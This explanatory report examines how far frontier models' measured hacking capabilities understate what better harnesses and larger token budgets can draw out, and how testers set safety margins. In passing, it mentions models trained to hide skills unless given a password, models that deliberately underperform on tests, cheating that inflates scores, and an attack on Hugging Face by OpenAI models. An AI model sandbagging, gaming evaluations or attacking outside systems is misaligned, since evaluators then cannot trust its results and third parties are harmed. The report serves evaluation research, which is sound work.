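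Later estimates are few and rough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency by a further factor of three each year. It also notes that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, their work for SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, Eli and Joel tried to extend the 2023 review into a trend. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that nobody knew how well enhancements combine. They recommended measuring dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on an "average task".

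Epoch AI has continued to use the measure, but mainly for improvements in training methods. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, it calculated the measure from experiments on its own small model, which avoids combining results from different papers. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress* also describes software progress as a cut in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Neither piece measures what a released model gains from a new setup.

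A compute-equivalent gain can also be expressed as months of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows more than tenfold a year. At tenfold growth, a gain of 5 equals about 8 months of progress and a gain of 20 about 16 months. Faster growth would shorten both.

### Converting AISI's result into months

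Time horizons allow a more recent conversion. With 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the leading models' hacking horizon in AISI's analysis rises from about 2 hours to about 14. The conversion asks how long new releases would take to reach 14 hours on the small budget:

*months* = log₂(14/2) × *months per doubling* ≈ 2.8 × *months per doubling*

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time.

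| Doubling time | Where it comes from | What the larger budget is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 22 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 13 months |
| 4 months | METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview | 11 months |
| 67 to 91 days | The past year's models on AISI's tasks, as The Decoder reported | 6 to 8 months |

The headroom in the middle rows equals 11 to 13 months of progress. If the faster recent trend continues, a developer would close the same gap in about half that time.

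All these figures assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate beyond AISI's longest task, which was 12 hours as of May. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If "about 2 hours" means anything from 1.5 to 2.5 hours, the 13 months becomes 12 to 15. Leaving out any single model changes AISI's 4.7-month doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which shifts the 13 months by a similar amount.

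The most important assumption is that the testers stopped at 2.5 million tokens. A developer that had tested with 50 million tokens would have none of this headroom, though it could still have missed gains from larger budgets or better harnesses.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar result in tests covered by The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget rose from 2 million to 10 million. That is 1.8 doublings, or about 10 months of progress at the rate Lyptus found since 2024, one doubling every 5.7 months.

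A tester can also estimate headroom without a trend line by finding a later model that matches the improved score in the old setup. UK AISI used this kind of matching to estimate that one open-weight model trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The website-hacking tests by Dhakal and colleagues allow a rough estimate of headroom by the same method. Plain Codex with GPT-5 solved 67.3% of the challenges in one attempt and 77.9% in two, while GPT-5.2, released four months later, solved 79.8% in one. Assuming steady progress between the two models, the second attempt raised the score as much as a little over three months of model progress would, and the specialised harness MAPTA raised it by about the same amount.

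### Whether headroom is shrinking

Some argue that headroom is shrinking because developers now train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. A model trained this way has already learned to plan, use tools and check its work, which users of older models had to arrange through prompts and harnesses. On this view, little easy improvement should be left at release, at least for tasks and budgets similar to those in training. Supporters add that tasks without a clear check, such as running a business, may still have headroom, but that a model's performance on checkable tasks gives a rough limit to it.

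Several results fit the view that better prompts and harnesses now add little to a model's measured capability. Prompt wording made no significant difference to reasoning models on the law-school test, and METR found no clear benefit from Claude Code or Codex. On the XBOW challenges, GPT-5 in MAPTA solved 76.9%, well below the 92.3% that GPT-5.5 solved in plain Codex. If harnesses could still add a lot, a year-old model in today's best harness should match today's models.

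Critics of the argument reply that nobody can list improvements that haven't been found yet. Most of what people now do with early models was unknown when those models came out. Better models may also help users find such improvements. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had models write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with a harness it wrote itself, and higher still with harnesses written by stronger models. A released model's headroom can therefore grow when a better model comes out. However, the most successful harnesses had much of the task's structure built in, so part of the improvement came from the model that wrote them.

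The strongest evidence against shrinking headroom concerns token budgets. AISI finds that newer models gain more from large budgets, so a fixed cap misses more of their capability each year. Among the past year's leading models, the horizon trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon on the small budget doubles every 67 to 91 days, it doubles four to five times a year, and the steeper trend adds about two and a half to three more doublings. That roughly equals today's gap of 2.8 doublings between the two budgets, which implies that the leading models of a year earlier gained almost nothing from the larger one. In March, AISI similarly reported that extra budget had rarely changed results until November 2025.

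The evidence for a widening gap is less clear when individual models are compared. AISI reports that one recent model's time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, a gain of 2.6 doublings. The leading models gained 2.8 doublings. From that model to the leading ones, the gap grew from about 3 hours to 12 hours, but by only 0.2 doublings.

Both sides can be right if headroom has two parts. Let *f*₀ be the testers' score, *M*₀ the best score that any prompt, tools and harness can reach with the testers' token budget and number of attempts, and *M* the best score with any budget. Then

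*headroom* = (*M*₀ − *f*₀) + (*M* − *M*₀)

Reinforcement learning mainly shrinks the first bracket, by bringing *f*₀ close to *M*₀. AISI's results mainly concern the second.

| All figures invented | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' score, *f*₀ | 20% | 50% |
| Best setup at the testers' budget, *M*₀ | 40% | 55% |
| Best setup at any budget, *M* | 46% | 78% |
| Headroom from a better setup | 20 points | 5 points |
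| Headroom from a larger budget | 6 points | 23 points |

Total headroom hardly changes in this example, but a tester who looked only for better prompts would conclude that it had nearly vanished.

Training can also shrink the second bracket. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained three small open-weight models on mathematics problems with a fixed budget shorter than their usual answers. This made the models more accurate within that budget, but they then gained less from a longer one. Whether this happens in leading models depends on how long their training runs are, which developers seldom publish. A developer that trains its model on long tasks but tests it with last year's short budget would leave the most headroom.

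There may also be limits to how much of a harness's benefit a model can learn through training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained "student" models to reproduce the results of a model working in a harness. Students the same size as that model did worse than it did with the harness, but the gap narrowed or closed when the students were larger, the reasoning was longer or the harness was simpler. The paper's mathematical explanation, which relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption in complexity theory, is that some searches need more sequential steps than a model can fit in a short chain of reasoning, however well it is trained. A harness can carry out such a search by calling the model repeatedly.

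A larger token budget doesn't always raise scores either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model, labelled Model E, gained almost nothing on *Cybench* from a much larger budget, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. A model that runs out of tokens on a task therefore wouldn't necessarily have solved it with more.

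The dispute matters less to testers than it seems. If reinforcement learning has brought out the easy gains, a tester should put less effort into prompts and more into long runs.

### Re-tests of released models

The most direct way to measure headroom is to test a released model again and compare the result with the original estimate. Few such comparisons have been published. In the clearest one, METR ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in their developers' own coding agents and found no reason to raise its estimates. METR had tried other groups' harnesses before, according to its reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*.

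Even that null result is consistent with a moderate gain, because the original estimates are very uncertain. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* gives a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. That range spans 2.2 doublings, almost as much as the gain AISI got from 20 times the tokens. But much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects two setups in the same way if both run on the same tasks. Such a paired re-test can therefore detect a smaller gain than the range suggests.

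A re-test can also change an estimate for reasons unrelated to the setup. During its comparison, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. It also checked for cheating, which can raise a score without any gain in skill. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a separate correction of a modelling error. A tester who doesn't repeat the old setup alongside the new one may mistake the effect of these corrections for headroom.

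OpenAI's later runs of ChatGPT agent changed a result, but chance could explain the change. AISI raised its view of Mythos Preview only after testing a version with new weights, and concluded that capability can jump without a new product name. AISI and Irregular ran released models with larger budgets in March 2026, but they published the results as evidence about testing methods and didn't revise any developer's estimate.

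Some testers have recommended further testing but haven't published any. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex couldn't carry out full multi-stage attacks, but added that other harnesses and elicitation methods might be needed to find its upper limit. No developer appears to have published a much higher estimate for the same weights after testing them with a better setup. That could mean that serious estimates usually leave little headroom, or that developers seldom retest a model once they have moved on to a newer one.

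GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a re-test can go unused. OpenAI said in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as High anyway. Lyptus then gave the model five times the tokens, and its measured horizon more than tripled. A revised estimate might have settled whether the model was High, but OpenAI had little reason to publish one because it had already applied the safeguards.

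## How testers and rules allow for later gains

A developer that waits for a measured score to reach a capability threshold will act too late if users then find a better setup. To avoid this, it can add a safety margin to cover the gain it expects users to make before its next test.

### Choosing a safety margin

With a margin, the developer strengthens its protections when

*measured score* + *expected gain before the next test* ≥ *threshold*

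Part of the gain may exist on the day of release, because some users already have a better setup than the testers. The rest builds up as users experiment. If *a* is the gap on release day, *r* the improvement per month and *t* the number of months until the next test, then

*expected gain* = *a* + *r* × *t*

In an invented example, the threshold is 60 puzzles out of 100, and the next test is six months away. Users start 8 puzzles ahead of the testers and gain 2 more each month, so the expected gain by the next test is 8 + 2 × 6 = 20 puzzles. The table shows the effect that three margins would have on two models that both gain exactly 20.

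| Margin | Model A (measured 45, users reach 65) | Model B (measured 35, users reach 55) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55, no new protections, and users pass the threshold | 45, no new protections, none needed |
| 20 | 65, protections in time | 55, no new protections, none needed |
| 30 | 75, protections in time | 65, protections that the model doesn't need |

With the 10-point margin, users get model A to the threshold after three and a half months, and for the next two and a half months it has protections meant for a weaker model. The developer who uses the 30-point margin pays for safeguards on model B that prevent little harm and may block legitimate work.

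Testing more often reduces only the part of the margin that grows with time. With a test every three months, the developer would need a margin of 14 and could leave model A as it is until the next test. Even with monthly tests, the developer would need a margin of 10.

The expected gain is too small a margin if missing a dangerous model costs much more than protecting a harmless one. Suppose protections cost $10 million and a missed crossing would cost $100 million. The developer should then act whenever the chance of a crossing before the next test exceeds 10%. If the developer estimates a 10% chance of a gain of 30 points or more, the right margin is 30 points, and spending $10 million to protect model B is a reasonable precaution.

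In an example protocol for testing autonomous AI, METR (2024) made adjusting for later gains a separate step. The developer decides what probability of catastrophe it will accept and estimates how capable an agent would have to be to cause one. It then tests the model, adjusts the score for gains from later elicitation or training, and compares the result with the threshold for its next action, such as deploying the model or training a larger one.

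METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks four times as long as those in the level below. Adding up a model's success rates on all the levels gives a number *L*, and

*horizon in hours* = 4ᴸ / 60

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the five lowest levels, and on none above them, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. A margin of one level would quadruple the horizon to 6.8 hours. A given margin multiplies the horizon by the same factor for weak and strong models. The sevenfold increase that AISI got from a larger token budget would correspond to 1.4 levels.

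### Evidence for the size of the margin

METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks to estimate how much later work might add to a model's capability. The raw model succeeded on 5% of them, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose among eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

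OpenAI's further training changed the weights, so only the last eight points count as headroom, and the true headroom could be zero. METR concluded that a model competently trained for agent work is probably hard to improve dramatically, though it still expected substantial headroom.

A margin based on this experiment would be too small for long hacking tasks today. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, whereas the newer models in AISI's tests were still improving at 50 million. The experiment also used general tasks, and METR thought that larger gains might still be possible in dangerous skills that developers had not tried to improve.

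In 2024, METR could avoid some of this uncertainty by setting a very low capability threshold. It judged that a model with a horizon score below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective training compute. GPT-5 later reached 2 hours 15 minutes on a time-horizon measure, which METR calculates differently. Leading models are now well above any threshold that low, so their developers need to estimate how much margin to leave for later gains.

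### Leaving less for users to find

A developer needs a smaller margin if its testers find most of the easy improvements themselves. METR (2024) published guidelines for this alongside its protocol. Testers improve the agent on practice tasks, run it on separate final tasks, and read the record of every run that falls short. They sort the failures into three groups:

- spurious failures, which a bug fix or a little training would remove on almost any task, such as a refusal or a harness that cuts off the instructions;
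- real failures, which have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept;
- tradeoffs, where a fix for one task might do harm on another, such as an agent that checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Testers either correct each spurious failure or count the run as a success, even in the final test. They try to fix real failures on the practice tasks but accept any that remain in the final test. They may treat tradeoffs as either kind of failure. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and 9 of its failures are spurious, its score could rise to 49. Testers then no longer need to include those nine points in their guess about later gains.

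The corrected score can be too high as well as too low. An agent that gets past a bug may fail at the next step, and METR acknowledges that testers may wrongly label a failure as spurious. At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the result and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR suggested checking this later by having another team try to beat the score. An elicitation bounty could also test it. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them and called its recommendations reasoned guesses.

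AISI uses a checklist to make its elicitation experiments comparable across teams. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for glaring failures, check that the agent is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI considers its norms for the more intuitive parts of the work to be still developing.

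Palisade tuned its setup on the same tasks that decided its final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends preventing this by splitting the tasks into three sets. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that includes nine countries and the European Union. Under its recommendation, testers explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune the setup on 70% to 80%, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

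This split can leave too few tasks for a precise result. With 100 tasks, the final set might contain 24. A score of 50% on 24 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points in each direction, and 20 points is the full safety margin in the invented example. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and testers with few tasks may need to write more. Under METR's protocol, testers who want to show that a model is below a threshold repeat the runs until the whole confidence interval is below it, or treat the model as above it. Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck within each task, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

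### Larger budgets and a second harness

Some testers now plot success against tokens used instead of reporting a single score, and raise the budget until the curve flattens. Under a rule in METR's protocol, the starting budget for computing is at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. At an illustrative $100 an hour, an expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,000, so the budget would be at least $4,000 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the harder Zero Energy range cost $429, so a budget of that size should rarely cut off a promising attempt.

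Testers can also guard against a poor harness by using a second one. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private hacking challenges, using both their own harness and one from Pattern Labs, which had written the challenges. The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges.

The second harness was meant to check that the results were consistent. It couldn't show what a longer run would achieve, because the model had only 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn. Rodriguez and colleagues saw the model make syntax errors and get stuck in loops, so more turns might have added little.

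When several harnesses are available, METR advises testers to use the one that performs best. They should choose it by its scores on the tuning tasks, because the highest of several final scores is often the one most inflated by luck.

Prompts and harnesses may fail to reveal a skill that training has hidden. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested this on models trained to hide skills unless given a password. Prompting recovered the skills on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered them from the most resistant type of model.

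### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets a condition much like Barnett and Thiergart's for trusting a failed test. A team of testers is a "bounding adversary" if it is at least as dangerous as the attackers it stands in for, and its best result is then an upper limit on what those attackers could do with the model.

The developer therefore has to compare the testers' labour and skills with the attackers'. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber such attackers and are individually more skilled. AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. A team of experts with a small token budget would be a poor stand-in for a criminal group that can spend more.

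Redwood Research raises an objection to its own method. Harnesses and training methods may improve a great deal after the test, and testers who set a limit in 2026 can't use a harness published in 2027. A developer also probably can't assemble a team that matches the entire machine-learning research community.

The proposed solution is to treat each test as valid for a limited period and then repeat it. Testers can keep up with a lone attacker because they can read the same publications. The safety margin still has to cover the delay between a method's publication and the next test.

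Repeating the test protects people only if the developer can act on the result. Redwood Research's solution therefore requires the AI software to remain secure on the developer's servers. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't take the model back, even if a new test shows that the model has become dangerous.

### Company policies and the EU Code

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" during development and before deployment. Because OpenAI releases models often, it plans to combine quick tests with occasional deeper studies. For models that might deliberately do badly on a test, its listed responses are to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability, which provides a safety margin for this one cause of low scores. New data can also lead OpenAI to reopen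 an assessment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

OpenAI based its August warning about Astra on a few days of test results and on experts' assessments. Before making a final classification, it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, Help Net Security reports. This caution resembles METR's rule that a model counts as above the threshold until testers can show otherwise. But OpenAI was allowing for uncertainty about what Astra could already do. To allow for later gains, a developer would also have to act on some models that are clearly below the threshold when it tests them.

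OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), published after the company had started rewriting the framework, says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release to customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. More reviews give the company more chances to notice a better setup, but only if its testers use the latest methods each time.

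The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. External validity means that a result holds outside the test. A developer would struggle to show this for a hacking score from a short run in a plain harness if its customers could easily get better results from the model.

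OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The document's subjects include risk assessment, incident response and updates to the framework. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's internal practices, some of which go further than the law requires.

Google DeepMind builds its safeguards under its Frontier Safety Framework. Rodriguez and colleagues say the company periodically attacks those safeguards to test them and uses new hacking evaluations to update its view of the threats. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is now in its third version, and an earlier version made an allowance for enhancements after testing. OpenAI says its capability reports parallel those in an Anthropic policy from before April 2025.

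Of these provisions, only a safety margin, or a cautious upper bound that serves the same purpose, protects people before anyone has found a better setup for the model. A rule for reopening assessments helps once someone has found one. A requirement for external validity can show that a test already draws out less capability than ordinary use does.

### Hosted models and open weights

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can still respond when users find an unexpected gain in capability, but it has far fewer options once people have downloaded the weights.

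| Step after release | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test again with new methods | Possible | Possible, for outsiders too |
| Strengthen classifiers or close accounts | Applies to all users of the service | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Limit tokens or tools | Possible within the service | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Withdraw the model | Ends access through the service | Stops new downloads from the developer only |
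| Warn likely targets | Possible | Possible |

A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that misuse in biology and hacking is a relatively small concern for a hosted model, because the developer will probably see small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs, and can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for crimes that attackers repeat many times, but less reassuring about an attacker who needs to succeed only once or who hides each step among ordinary requests. A thief who copies the weights also escapes any later restriction, which is why METR's protocol includes a threshold for merely possessing them.

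Publishing a model's weights requires a much larger margin than hosting the model. In the invented example, model B scored 35 and needed no new protections for six months as a hosted model. If the developer published its weights, the margin would have to cover the whole time people might use them. After one year, the expected gain would be 8 + 2 × 12 = 32 points, which would take model B to 67, past the threshold of 60.

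Users of open weights can also fine-tune the model, and METR says a decision to publish weights has to account for this. The margin should include the resulting gain, even though it isn't headroom. A model can therefore be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download, even with the same test results.

### Cost, short testing periods and false alarms

METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Much of the work is reading failed attempts, which takes skilled people. Outside testers often have less money than developers, and the International Network leaves open whether it is good practice to run cheaper versions of a test that use less compute.

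Spending more money can't remove all the delays in testing. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they have to wait for results before they know what to fix. Five rounds of runs and repairs would take about nine days even if every repair were instant. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, so a month of testing for every release would be a substantial delay.

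Even with more time before release, testers couldn't try everything. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, another forum post, drew the objection that the most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, because other people later build better harnesses for the model. Its author largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. These versions already exist, so a developer could test them without predicting what others will build.

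A wide margin also produces more false alarms. METR said in 2024 that a developer whose model crosses an early-warning threshold should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive protections. This costs less if the alarm is false, but a developer under pressure to release a model could design the new tests to produce the result it wants. METR therefore called for independent experts to examine both the tests and the results.

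Pausing also delays a developer's work. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped its deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal. Many research projects related to Astra or hacking also stopped until they could meet stricter security standards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the tighter safeguards to both the early evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, so the warning about Astra accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI later rated Astra Critical, which confirmed the warning.
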